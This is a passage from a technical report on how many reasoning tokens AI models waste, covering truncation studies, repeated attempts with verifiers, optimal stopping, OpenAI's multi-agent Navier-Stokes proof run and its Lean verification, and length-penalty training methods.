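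The change from Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7 is more informative, since the developer is the same and the newer model wrote about a quarter as much. Overall accuracy was similar, but it rose from 70% to 85% in science and fell from 88% to 81% in mathematics. These are differences of six and seven questions, so they may be partly luck, but some of the longer mathematical reasoning in 4.6 may have been useful.

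A small model can also waste computation by writing at length about problems it can't solve. Qwen3.5-9B, which has 9 billion parameters, averaged about 116,000 tokens per answer and got 21.5% right. A larger model in the same family, with 17 billion active parameters, averaged about 26,000 tokens and got 67.5% right. At roughly 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, the small model used 2.1 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per answer and the large one 0.9 × 10¹⁵, excluding attention.

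### Shorter solutions to the same problem

When two models solve the same problem and one uses more tokens, that model could in principle use fewer, but perhaps only if it were a better model. Asking the same model a question several times avoids this difficulty. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (Balachandran, Chen and colleagues, 2025) repeated each question five times and found that token use often varied widely, even on questions the model always got right. If a model gives two correct answers of different lengths, it didn't need the extra tokens in the longer one.

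*TRiMS* (2026) reports that as more reasoning chains are sampled from a model, the shortest correct one gets shorter until it levels off at the model's "minimal sufficient length". Like token complexity, this length is specific to one model and how it currently reasons. Finding the shortest correct chain also takes extra compute, because the model has to generate the others too.

In *ChainPrune* (2026), the correct chain with the fewest tokens also had the fewest reasoning steps for only 34% of the mathematics questions. A chain may use few tokens because its argument is direct, or because it states a roundabout argument in terse notation.

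In *Mitigating Strategy-Selection Bias in Reasoning for More Effective Test-Time Scaling*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025) define a strategy's minimum token requirement as the fewest tokens that cover all its essential steps. A geometric solution might need fewer tokens than an algebraic one, so a model that always uses algebra would use more tokens than necessary even if it wrote nothing redundant. When they sampled 500 solutions per problem from GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model without reasoning training, the most common strategy often accounted for more than twice as many solutions as all the others combined.

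Suppose a model solves a problem in 160 tokens, and a second system then solves it correctly in 40. The first solution was at least four times as long as necessary, and an even shorter correct solution than the second may exist.

As with a stored proof, writing down a known solution takes much less compute than finding it, so the 40-token solution doesn't show that the first model could have solved the problem with 40 tokens. A solver has to choose a method and may have to try several. The 40 tokens include none of that work, nor any hidden reasoning that the second system did first. A fair estimate of the excess requires a short solution from a system that also had to search for it.

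*Hint Tuning* (2026) comes closer to this by comparing reasoning models with ordinary chat models that have to solve the same problems themselves. The chat models used 5 to 8 times fewer tokens, including on problems that both kinds of model solved. But a chat model can't help shorten the reasoning on problems that only the reasoning model can solve.

### Cutting the chain short

Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, tested how much of a finished chain the model itself could do without. They had four open reasoning models from 2025 solve 60 school problems from GSM8K and 150 competition problems from MATH-500, three times each, and kept the 1,880 correct chains. They divided each chain into steps, mostly at paragraph breaks and at words such as "so", "wait" and "however". Then they stopped the model after the first step and asked for its answer, did the same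 after the second step, and so on. The redundancy of a chain is

$$\rho = 1-\frac{k^*}{N}$$

where *N* is the number of steps and *k*\* the earliest step after which the model gives the right answer. If a 20-step chain first leads to the right answer after step 4, its redundancy is 80%.

Average redundancy was between 61% and 93%, depending on the model and the test. On level 5 of MATH-500, the hardest level, it was lower but still between 46% and 85%. For six of the eight combinations of model and test, at least half of the correct chains needed only their first step.

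That last result is suspicious because the first step often does little more than restate the problem, so in those cases the model could probably have answered with no chain at all. This fits Redwood Research's finding that good models solve many short competition problems without written reasoning. The measure also tends to overstate redundancy, because it takes the earliest success. A long chain gives the model dozens of chances to hit on the right answer, and any wrong answers it would have given after later steps don't count. When Zhai and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-4o-mini reading the partial chains and giving the answers, the redundancy fell to between 31% and 60%. These figures still partly reflect how well GPT-4o-mini solves the problems by itself.

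Cutting every chain at the same fraction of its length reveals less redundancy. In *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025), keeping the first three quarters of each chain preserved over 90% of the correct answers, and keeping the first half preserved about three quarters of them. Much of the redundancy that Zhai and colleagues found can be removed only by someone who already knows the answer and can see when the model first reaches it.

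### Overthinking and underthinking

*Overthinking* is reasoning past the point where it improves the answer. *Underthinking* is ending the reasoning, or dropping a promising approach, too early. A model can do both, using thousands of tokens to recheck an easy sum and too few on a hard proof.

Zhai and colleagues attribute overthinking to training that rewards correct answers equally regardless of length. In their mathematical model, a problem needs *K* successful steps, each attempt at a step succeeds with probability *p*, and the policy can also idle or stop. Their claimed proof that no policy with a finite expected length is optimal under such a reward is wrong as stated, because a policy that works until it has *K* successes and then stops always solves the problem, in about *K*/*p* steps on average. Still, the reward doesn't favor stopping promptly, and if a model can't detect whether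 it has finished, continuing always improves its chance of being correct. Adding a length penalty in training creates an incentive to stop.

Lee, Rush and Vafa (2025), in *Critical Thinking*, looked for the reasoning length at which a model is most often right, which they call the *critical length*. They used ten tasks that can be solved by a finite automaton, a simple machine with a fixed set of states that moves from one state to another as it reads each symbol. For example, an automaton that checks whether a string of bits has an even number of ones needs two states, "even so far" and "odd so far", and makes one move per bit. These tasks let the researchers vary the number of moves and the number of states separately.

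They sampled answers without instructions about length, grouped them by length, and calculated the accuracy of each group. In each combination of model and task, accuracy rose with length to a peak and then fell. Averaged over the models, the length at which accuracy peaked had a correlation of 0.80 with the number of moves but only 0.23 with the number of states. The stronger correlation with moves makes sense, since each move depends on the result of the one before.

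Accuracy may fall after the peak because a model that has lost track of a problem tends to go on for longer, rather than because the extra reasoning causes errors. Lee, Rush and Vafa raised accuracy by predicting the critical length for a new problem and discarding answers of other lengths, from 94.3% to 97.0% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 96.3% to 97.5% for o3-mini. But this method would work equally well if a long answer were only a sign that the model had lost track.

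The same doubt applies to the response lengths that Zhai and colleagues recorded on MATH-500. With its responses sorted by length, DeepSeek-R1 was right on 80% of the shortest tenth, 93% of the third and fourth tenths, and 44% of the longest tenth. The longest responses probably came disproportionately from hard problems, and some may have hit the token limit. Qwen3-30B-Thinking was still right on 84% of its longest tenth.

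A better test is to give the model the same questions at a higher effort setting. If accuracy falls, researchers call this *inverse scaling* in test-time compute. In *The Reasoning Tax*, Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026) compiled results of this kind, mostly from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Their score for each increase in effort is the change in accuracy, in percentage points, divided by the factor by which token use grew. The token factors in this table are calculated from those scores.

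| Model and change in effort | Test | Growth in tokens | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, medium to extra high | AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 2.3 times | +2.3 points |
| GPT-5.2, medium to extra high | MMLU-Pro (general exam) | 5.9 times | +1.5 points |
| GPT-5.2, medium to extra high | LiveCodeBench (programming) | 3.3 times | −0.5 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high to max | GPQA Diamond (science) | 2.7 times | −1.7 points |
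| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high to max | Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 1.6 times | +2.4 points |

Accuracy fell in two of the five cases, but by very little. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so 1.7 points is about three questions. This is fairly good evidence that more reasoning sometimes doesn't help 2026 models, but only weak evidence that it makes them worse. Wani and colleagues found that the benefit of reasoning depended more on the kind of task than on its difficulty. Reasoning helped a lot where each step depends on the last, as in competition mathematics, and little on tests that mostly require knowledge. A model that doesn't know a fact can rarely work it out by reasoning for longer.

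The same kind of data also shows underthinking. V4.1-Flash scored 40 points higher on MathArena Apex at full effort than at the low setting, so at low effort it was stopping well short of what it could do. DeepSeek-R1 may also underthink, since its shortest responses were less accurate than somewhat longer ones, even though the shortest were probably for some of the easier problems.

### Whether the extra tokens buy reliability

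One could object that these studies judge a check by its result. Suppose a model uses 1,000 tokens to check each answer and catches an error 5% of the time. The check looks like waste in the other 95% of cases, but without it the model would get one more question in twenty wrong. Each additional correct answer therefore takes 20,000 tokens, which may be well worthwhile. The redundancy measure of Zhai and colleagues has this problem, since it counts a check as redundant when it confirms a correct result and as necessary when it corrects a mistake.

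The objection is right about some of the tokens. GPT-5.5 gained 4 points on OckBench by writing 2.8 times as much, and in *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, halving the chains of reasoning lost many correct answers. But the objection justifies the full length only if checks are about equally useful wherever they occur, and the evidence is against that.

*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026) examines the probability a model assigns to each token relative to the rest of the response. One example tracks the word "wait", which often introduces a check, through a single chain of reasoning. The first "wait", at token 54, led the model to discover that it had misread the problem. A later one, at token 1,273, led it to question a step it had already confirmed, which took another 700 tokens. The model gave the early ones higher than average probability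 for that response and the late ones much lower. One chain is weak evidence, but the pattern suggests that it is possible to keep the useful checks and drop many of the others.

Zeng and colleagues then trained models to do this, rewarding or protecting the stretches of text with high relative probability and discouraging the rest once a response ran long. Across four mathematics tests, Qwen-8B's average response shrank by 76%, from 6,252 tokens to 1,476, while its accuracy rose from 61.9% to 62.7%. If most of the removed text had been guarding against mistakes, accuracy should have dropped.

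The comparison makes the training look somewhat better than it was. Responses were limited to 8,192 tokens, and the original model averaged 7,737 on AIME, so many of its attempts must have been cut off before it reached an answer. MATH-500 is a fairer test because the original averaged 4,412 tokens there. Training cut this to 1,008, and accuracy fell from 89.2% to 88.6%, or about three questions. The training may also have taught the model some mathematics, which would hide part of the loss from shorter reasoning. The effect on accuracy varied between models, and not simply with their size. DeepScaleR-1.5B lost 3.5 points on average, and its AIME score fell from 26.7% to 20.0%, a difference of only two problems out of 30. The smaller Qwen-0.6B gained 1.6 points on average.

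So insurance against mistakes can't explain most of the length of a model's reasoning on problems it nearly always solves. It is a much stronger explanation on problems near the limit of the model's ability, where text that looks redundant in one attempt may be necessary in the next.

### The size of the excess

Each factor in the table is the number of tokens a model used divided by the number that was enough in the comparison, so a factor of 1 would mean no excess.

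| Kind of task | Factor | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 3 to 13, or 1.5 to 2.5 with GPT-4o-mini giving the answers | Truncation of four open models from 2025, Zhai and colleagues |
| Hardest level of MATH-500 | 2 to 6.5 | Same models and method |
| MATH-500, all levels | about 4 | Qwen-8B before and after retraining, Zeng and colleagues |
| Logic puzzles with many updates | 2.3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro against o4-mini, Kaiser and colleagues |
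| Programming | 3 within one model, 19 between models | GPT-5.2 at two effort settings, Wani and colleagues; DeepSeek-V4-Flash against GPT-5.5 at equal accuracy, Du and colleagues |
| Science questions | 3 within one model, 21 between models | DeepSeek V4 Pro at two effort settings, Wani and colleagues; DeepSeek-V4-Flash against GPT-5.4 at equal accuracy, Du and colleagues |

The factors of 19 and 21 come from questions that Du and colleagues chose for their wide spread, so they are better read as extremes. Excluding them, a factor of two to ten is a fair estimate for reasoning models on mathematics, logic, programming and science questions they can already answer. School problems fall near the top of that range and hard competition problems near the bottom. The earlier experiments on token complexity gave a similar factor, 3 to 11, for models without reasoning training.

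Most of the detailed measurements come from open models released in 2025. The newest models compared date from spring 2026, and the best of them already write several times fewer tokens than competing models for the same accuracy, so a factor of ten is probably too high for those. All the factors are based on token counts from questions with short, checkable answers, and they assume that a model could know when to stop, which it often can't. The excess could be far smaller or far larger for long software projects or research mathematics, where a model may fail on most attempts, and these methods can't measure it without a correct answer to compare with.

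## Repeated attempts and the returns on more compute

On a problem near the limit of a model's ability, most attempts fail, and the failures use most of the tokens. The model can still solve the problem by trying repeatedly if it has a *verifier*, a procedure that checks whether a proposed answer is correct, such as a software test or a proof checker. The compute this takes depends mainly on how likely each attempt is to succeed.

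### Trying until an answer passes

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then *k* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. The chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

and the first success takes 1/*p* attempts on average. The table assumes attempts of 10,000 tokens and a verifier that is never wrong and costs nothing to run.

| Success rate per attempt | Average tokens to the first success | Tokens for a 95% chance of success |
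|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000,000 | 2,990,000 (299 attempts) |
| 10% | 100,000 | 290,000 (29 attempts) |

The budget for a 95% chance of success is about three times the average number of attempts needed, because it has to cover unlucky runs. A system rarely uses the whole budget, since it stops at the first success. With a success rate of 1% and a cap of 299 attempts, it makes 95 attempts on average.

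In principle, this method needs no skill. Achille and Soatto (2025) point out in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* that a system could eventually solve any problem that has a solution and a verifier by listing every possible answer and testing each one. The time this takes grows exponentially with the length of the answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible answers of 20 tokens. Universal search, a theoretical method that runs programs instead of listing answers, has a similar guarantee and a similar problem. Achille and Soatto conclude that accuracy alone is a misleading measure of intelligence, and that success per unit of time or compute is a better one.

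Saving partial results can greatly reduce the number of tokens a search needs. Suppose a solution has two stages of 5,000 tokens, and each stage succeeds 1% of the time. A complete attempt succeeds once in 10,000 tries, so the first success takes 100 million tokens on average. If the verifier can check the first stage separately, the system can repeat that stage until it succeeds, save the result, and then repeat the second stage until it succeeds too. That takes about 200 tries of 5,000 tokens, or one million tokens.

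### Why average gains follow the logarithm of compute

For a single problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. *Coverage*, the share of a benchmark's problems that at least one attempt solves, rises much more slowly because the problems differ in difficulty. For example, a test might have five equal groups of problems, with success rates per attempt of 10%, 1%, 0.1%, 0.01% and 0.001%.

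| Attempts per problem | Expected coverage |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 15% |
| 100 | 35% |
| 1,000 | 55% |
| 10,000 | 75% |
| 100,000 | 93% |

From 10 attempts to 10,000, every tenfold increase adds about 20 points, because it brings roughly one more group within reach. In other words, coverage is linear in the logarithm of compute. The same happens if success rates are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 1 and some very small *p*<sub>min</sub>. Coverage is then about

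$$\frac{\ln k+0.58}{\ln(1/p_{\min})}$$

as long as *k* is at least ten or so and well below 1/*p*<sub>min</sub>. The straight line comes from the mix of problems. If every problem had a success rate of 0.1%, coverage would climb from 5% to 95% while the number of attempts rose only 58-fold.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured coverage on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs. An open DeepSeek model solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt each and 56% with 250, a gain of about 17 percentage points for each tenfold increase in attempts. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) found that the failure rate on each problem fell exponentially, as the formula predicts, but that a small share of problems with extremely low success rates was enough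 to make the average failure rate fall more slowly.

More recent studies compare many systems by accuracy and compute. The systems that no other system beats on both form the *frontier*. In the OckBench comparison by Du and colleagues, the frontier runs from GPT-5.4 at medium effort to GPT-5.5 at medium and then GPT-5.5 at extra high. The first step added 4 points of accuracy and used 1.5 times as many tokens. The second added another 4 points but used 2.8 times as many tokens as the step before, so returns were already worse than logarithmic as accuracy approached 90%.

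The gain from doubling the tokens also varies a lot between tests. It is about 7 points for V4.1-Flash on DeepSeek's eight reasoning benchmarks, but only 0.6 points for GPT-5.2 on MMLU-Pro, in the results that Wani and colleagues compiled. These figures come from longer reasoning, not repeated attempts, but the averaging works the same way, since each increase in length lets the model solve a few more problems.

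Balachandran and colleagues tested repeated attempts using perfect verifiers. On some tasks, ordinary models given many attempts came close to the average score of the best reasoning models of early 2025. On other tasks, a large gap remained even after very many attempts. So repetition can replace better reasoning only where the weaker model sometimes succeeds.

### Verifiers that make mistakes

Real verifiers sometimes accept wrong answers. If a verifier accepts every right answer and a fraction *f* of wrong ones, the first answer it accepts is right with probability

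$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}$$

The number of attempts does not appear in this formula, so spending more compute on attempts can't make the accepted answer more reliable. With *f* = 1%, the accepted answer is right 92% of the time when *p* = 10%, half the time when *p* = 1%, and 1% of the time when *p* = 0.01%. Harder problems therefore need stricter verifiers. For the accepted answer to be right 95% of the time when *p* = 1%, the verifier can accept at most about one in 1,900 wrong answers.

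A verifier does less damage by rejecting right answers than by accepting wrong ones. If it rejects half of the right answers but never accepts a wrong one, it only doubles the average number of attempts needed.

In *Inference Scaling fLaws*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found the more harmful kind of error in programming benchmarks, where incorrect programs can pass incomplete tests. They report that weaker models produced more of these false successes, so no number of attempts let a weak model match the accuracy of a sufficiently strong model's single attempt.

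Without a verifier, a system needs another way to choose among its answers. Majority voting works if the right answer is the most common one. If the model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, more votes make the wrong choice more likely. Brown and colleagues tested a small Llama model on MATH, a set of competition problems. When they raised the number of attempts from 100 to 10,000, coverage (the share of problems with at least one right answer) rose from 83% to 98%, but the accuracy of the answers chosen by voting or a scoring model rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

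### Attempts that share a mistake

The formula for repeated attempts also assumes that the attempts are independent. Attempts that build on the same plan, or on each other's notes, can all fail for the same reason. Suppose a shared plan has a 50% chance of being sound, and each attempt succeeds 20% of the time if the plan is sound and never otherwise. The average success rate is 10%, so the formula gives a 95% chance that at least one of 29 attempts succeeds. The actual chance is about 50%, and a thousand attempts would do no better. Making a new plan for each attempt would remove this limit.

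Separate samples from one model don't share notes, but they still come from the same weights. If the model lacks an idea that the problem requires, the success rate per sample, *p*, may be practically zero, and almost all the samples will then fail even though they are independent. Different prompts or models can help, because some may have a much higher success rate on that problem.

### Spending according to difficulty

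Making the same number of attempts at every problem wastes compute on easy problems and hopeless ones. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) tried to reduce this waste in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*. They sorted MATH problems into five levels by how often a version of Google's PaLM 2 solved them, then chose the best method for each level and compute budget.

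On easy problems, having the model repeatedly revise one answer worked best. On harder problems, a mix of revisions and fresh attempts worked best, because the first approach was more likely to be entirely wrong. Choosing the method according to difficulty matched the results of plain repeated sampling with as little as a quarter of the compute. On the hardest problems, none of these methods helped much, and a larger model was a better use of the compute.

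The fourfold saving doesn't count the compute used to estimate each problem's difficulty. The researchers estimated difficulty from 2,048 samples per problem, far more than they then used to answer the problem. A practical system would need to predict difficulty with little compute or learn it from the attempts themselves.

### When to stop

A system that can verify whether an answer is right can stop at its first success. Many tasks have no clear stopping point, because a program can usually be made faster and an essay can usually be improved. The system then has to weigh the likely improvement from another attempt against the compute it would take. Achille and Soatto treat this as a *Pandora's box problem*, assuming that the system can forecast how good further attempts will be.

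The economist Martin Weitzman solved that problem in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979). Each closed box *i* contains an unknown reward *X*<sub>i</sub> and costs *c*<sub>i</sub> to open. The searcher knows how likely each reward is, can open the boxes in any order, and finally keeps the best reward found. Weitzman gave each box a *reservation value* *z*<sub>i</sub>, defined by

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max(X_i-z_i,\,0)\right]=c_i$$

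If the searcher already has a reward of *z*<sub>i</sub>, the expected improvement from opening box *i* equals its cost. The best strategy is to open boxes in descending order of reservation value and to stop when the best reward so far is at least as high as the reservation value of every closed box.

For a language model, a box is one more attempt by a given method. Suppose each attempt gets a score spread evenly between 0 and 100 and uses compute worth 2 points. The expected improvement over a score of *z* is (100 − *z*)²/200, which equals 2 when *z* = 80. So the model should stop as soon as it scores 80 or more, which takes five attempts on average. If each attempt used a quarter as much compute, the threshold would rise to 90 and the average to ten attempts. Because of the extra attempts, average total compute would fall by half instead of three quarters.

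The rule also determines which method to try first. An attempt that uses *c* tokens and earns a reward *V* with probability *p*, and otherwise nothing, has a reservation value of *V* − *c*/*p*. Suppose a solution is worth 1,000,000 tokens. A short attempt that uses 10,000 tokens and succeeds 10% of the time has a reservation value of 900,000. A long attempt that uses 50,000 tokens and succeeds 40% of the time has a reservation value of 875,000. The short attempt should come first because its reservation value is higher, even though it is much less likely to succeed.

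Weitzman's rule assumes that opening one box reveals nothing about the others. In practice, failures are evidence that a problem is too hard. If a model's success rate on a problem is equally likely to be 10% or zero, then after 29 failures the chance that it can solve the problem at all falls to 4.5%, and the next attempt has a 0.45% chance of success. A system that ignored this would keep trying for far too long. Achille and Soatto note that tree search gives the best worst-case guarantee if a system can't forecast the benefit of further effort at all.

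### The Navier–Stokes run

OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 appears to be the largest recent search with published figures. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. But he hasn't disclosed how much compute it took, as Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out.

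The Navier–Stokes problem asks whether a three-dimensional fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. According to OpenAI's own account, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), its researchers began work on 1 September, after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two of these problems. They set a new internal model to work on all the open ones and a few other problems. The agents running the model could execute code, read a stored copy of the internet and exchange messages within their group.

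OpenAI had some groups try to prove that the fluid always stays smooth and others that it can break down. Meanwhile, nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours on an easier question about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, and showed that such a fluid can break down. OpenAI then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising problem. It moved agents over from the other Millennium problems, gave them the Euler result, and switched to a further trained version of the model when one became available. It also used Codex, its coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to others.

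A group of about 10,000 agents found a Navier–Stokes proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. The proof describes a fluid at rest that a smooth force sets in motion. The fluid forms a vortex that shrinks and speeds up without limit while its total energy stays finite. The Navier–Stokes work used 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens, out of 4.9 million messages and about 300 billion tokens for all the problems together.

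OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculated that 300 billion output tokens would cost $15 million at the public prices of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. At that rate the Navier–Stokes share would cost $6.5 million, but the real cost of running the internal model is unknown.

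This was very different from 10,000 independent attempts, because the Euler result served as a saved partial result and OpenAI moved agents to the problem where success looked most likely. That decision resembles Weitzman's rule. The 130 billion tokens therefore cover only the search that succeeded. Someone planning to attack a Millennium problem should also count the other 170 billion, most of which presumably went to problems that stayed unsolved.

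The agents also had outside help. The rumour suggested that a solution was within reach, and Martin Hairer said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that mathematicians already expected this problem to be solved next. The rumour concerned Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who turned out to have solved a version of the Euler problem. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw their work before its release. It can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely.

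### How far the proof has been verified

After the agents had finished, GPT-6 Astra spent 17 hours translating the result into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Lean is about as close to a perfect verifier as anyone has. A small program called the kernel does the checking. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that the kernel has had bugs, but that programmers have written separate versions of it in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to occur in another. This reliability matters when a search has a tiny success rate, because if the verifier accepted even a small fraction of the wrong proofs, most of the proofs it accepted would be wrong.

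But Lean checks only the proof it is given. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares OpenAI's Lean code with its written paper and finds that they don't match. One lemma in OpenAI's paper bounds a function's derivatives using four additional derivatives of the input, while the closest Lean theorem needs five, so it is weaker. Elsewhere, both the bound and the argument for it differ.

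A simple experiment from the same study shows how this can happen. The researchers gave Astra a proof, based on a wrong factorisation, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative for *x* ≥ −1, and asked it to write that argument in Lean. Astra instead found the right factorisation and returned a valid proof, so the Lean check succeeded even though the original argument was wrong.

Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, and they don't claim that OpenAI's written proof contains an error. By early November, Hansen thought the mismatch was unlikely to be fatal, and OpenAI said its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. The evidence for the theorem is therefore strong, but the 166-page paper still needs ordinary review. The Clay Mathematics Institute had not accepted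 the result by 10 September, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, and OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the prize.

On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Their proof may eventually provide a separate check, but nobody outside their team had checked it when Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* appeared shortly afterwards.

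### Search, coordination and duplication

Going by the published totals, if 10,000 agents wrote all 130 billion tokens, each wrote about 13 million on average, or 41 per second for 88 hours. One agent working at that speed would have needed about a century. At 1,000 tokens a page, the finished paper has about 166,000 tokens, so the agents wrote nearly 800,000 tokens for every token in it. Most of those tokens can't simply be counted as waste, because nobody knew in advance which approaches would fail.

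Writing messages was probably a small part of the work. If the average message had 500 tokens, the 2.7 million messages made up about 1% of the output, or 10% if the average was 5,000 tokens. Reading them may have taken much more compute. If 100 agents read each 500-token message, the agents read 135 billion tokens in total, more than they wrote. OpenAI hasn't published the number of input tokens, so coordination could have used little compute or more than everything else combined.

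Duplication is even harder to estimate. Thousands of agents with the same weights probably tried many of the same ideas, and groups that couldn't talk to each other would have repeated work until OpenAI pooled their results. A second proof would be another sign of duplication, unless Astra found it while writing the Lean version. Some repetition is useful, because when two agents separately reach the same result, each one checks the other's work.

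Sunehag argues in general terms that a group of agents can outperform its members and still need more total work than a single system with the same combined resources, partly because organising the group takes work. That is plausible here, but it can't be confirmed from the figures, which leave out the model's size, the tokens per group, the compute used by tools, and the number of agents at each stage. It is also unclear whether the 130 billion tokens include the Lean translation.

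The run's effect on later work is also uncertain. The mathematician James Maynard told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. Sunehag cites one early study that makes part of the construction easier to understand.

OpenAI could use its internal logs to measure how often agents repeated each other and to identify which messages contributed to the proof. To learn whether 1,000 agents would have found the proof with fewer tokens, it would need further runs with different numbers of agents, on problems whose solutions the model has not seen.

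## Methods that reach the same answer with less computation

If a model writes two to ten times more tokens than it needs on problems it can already solve, the obvious remedy is to train it to write fewer. Developers can also stop its reasoning early, reuse work from earlier problems, reduce the computation needed for each token, or give part of the work to an ordinary program. Most of these methods either reduce accuracy somewhat or move computation somewhere else, so the size of a saving means little unless those effects are counted too.

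### Training for shorter chains

A reward for correctness alone gives a model no reason to be brief, as *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) points out, so developers usually subtract something for length, as DeepSeek does for its effort levels. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, published one of the simplest versions. They added an instruction such as "Think for 1,000 tokens" to each training problem, with a random target between 100 and 4,000, and used the reward

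$$r=\mathbb{1}[\text{correct}]-\alpha\,|n_{\text{target}}-n|$$

where the first term is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, *n* is the length of the response, and α is 0.0003. Missing the target by 1,000 tokens costs 0.3, and missing it by 3,333 costs as much as a right answer earns.

This reward encourages padding, because a right answer that comes in well under the target loses points. Aggarwal and Welleck therefore trained a further version, L1-Max, in which the target is a maximum:

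$$r=\mathbb{1}[\text{correct}]\times\text{clip}\big(\alpha\,(n_{\text{target}}-n)+0.5,\;0,\;1\big)$$

Here "clip" raises values below 0 to 0 and lowers values above 1 to 1. The table shows what four attempts at one problem would earn with a target of 1,000 tokens.

| Attempt | Correctness only | Exact target | Maximum (L1-Max) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 400 tokens | 1 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Right, 1,000 tokens | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
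| Right, 3,000 tokens | 1 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The training algorithm makes an attempt more probable if its reward is above the group's average and less probable if it is below. With correctness alone, the average is 0.75, so training reinforces all three right answers equally. With the exact target, the average is about 0.56, and the 3,000-token answer becomes less probable even though it is right. L1-Max raises the probability of the 400-token answer most and lowers that of the 3,000-token answer as if it were wrong. When every attempt at an easy problem is right, a correctness reward provides no training signal, but a length term still makes the shorter attempts more probable.

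Aggarwal and Welleck trained two versions of a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics, one to match a target length exactly and the other, L1-Max, to stay within a maximum. The exact version missed its targets by about 3% on average in mathematics and by 20% to 40% in other subjects. It scored about one percentage point lower than the same model trained without length targets. L1-Max matched that model's score, sometimes using half as many tokens as the exact version. With budgets of 512 and 1,024 tokens, both versions scored 20 to 25 points higher than a model that was cut off at the limit, so training had taught them to plan for a small budget. But the model trained without length targets had also trained with a limit of 4,000 tokens, while the original model could write up to 24,000. The one-point loss is therefore weak evidence of how much accuracy would be lost on problems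 that need very long chains. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes training a larger commercial model with both the exact and the maximum-length rewards, using targets of up to 16,384 tokens.

A length penalty that is too large makes answers shorter but less accurate. In *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026), a deduction of 0.005 per token cut a 1-billion-parameter model's average answer on school arithmetic from 78 tokens to 29, while its accuracy fell from 53.9% to 35.6%. The average reward still rose, because saving 49 tokens added about 0.25 and losing 18 points of accuracy subtracted only 0.18. The deduction was 17 times as large as L1's, and a 78-token answer had little excess to remove.

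How the penalty is divided among a chain's steps also affects length and accuracy. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found that a fixed penalty for every step badly hurt accuracy on AIME, probably because it discouraged the long reasoning that hard problems need. Dividing a total penalty unevenly among the steps produced shorter chains than dividing it evenly (3,486 tokens versus 4,676), with the same average accuracy.

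Many newer methods penalise length only in correct answers, so that a model isn't pushed to give up quickly on problems it gets wrong. Zeng and colleagues used such a method to get the 76% cut described earlier. Their other variant adds a bonus for stretches to which the model assigns relatively high probability. With it, Qwen-8B's average response on MATH-500 shrank from 4,412 tokens to 1,462 and its accuracy rose from 89.2% to 94.2%, though some of the improvement may come from the extra mathematics training.

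A developer can also train a model to use fewer tokens without penalizing each one. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (2026) gives a model three problems and 5,120 tokens to share among them. If the model uses too many on the first problem, it may run out before finishing the third and lose the reward for solving it, so it learns to use fewer tokens on easy problems and leave more for hard ones. Other methods listed in *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026) lower the token limit during training, or adjust the length penalty according to how often the model solves each problem.

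### Stopping when the answer has settled

Early stopping cuts reasoning short without changing the model's weights. At intervals, the software copies the unfinished chain of reasoning, ends the reasoning in the copy, and asks the model for an answer. If the answer looks final, the software returns it. Otherwise, the original chain continues.

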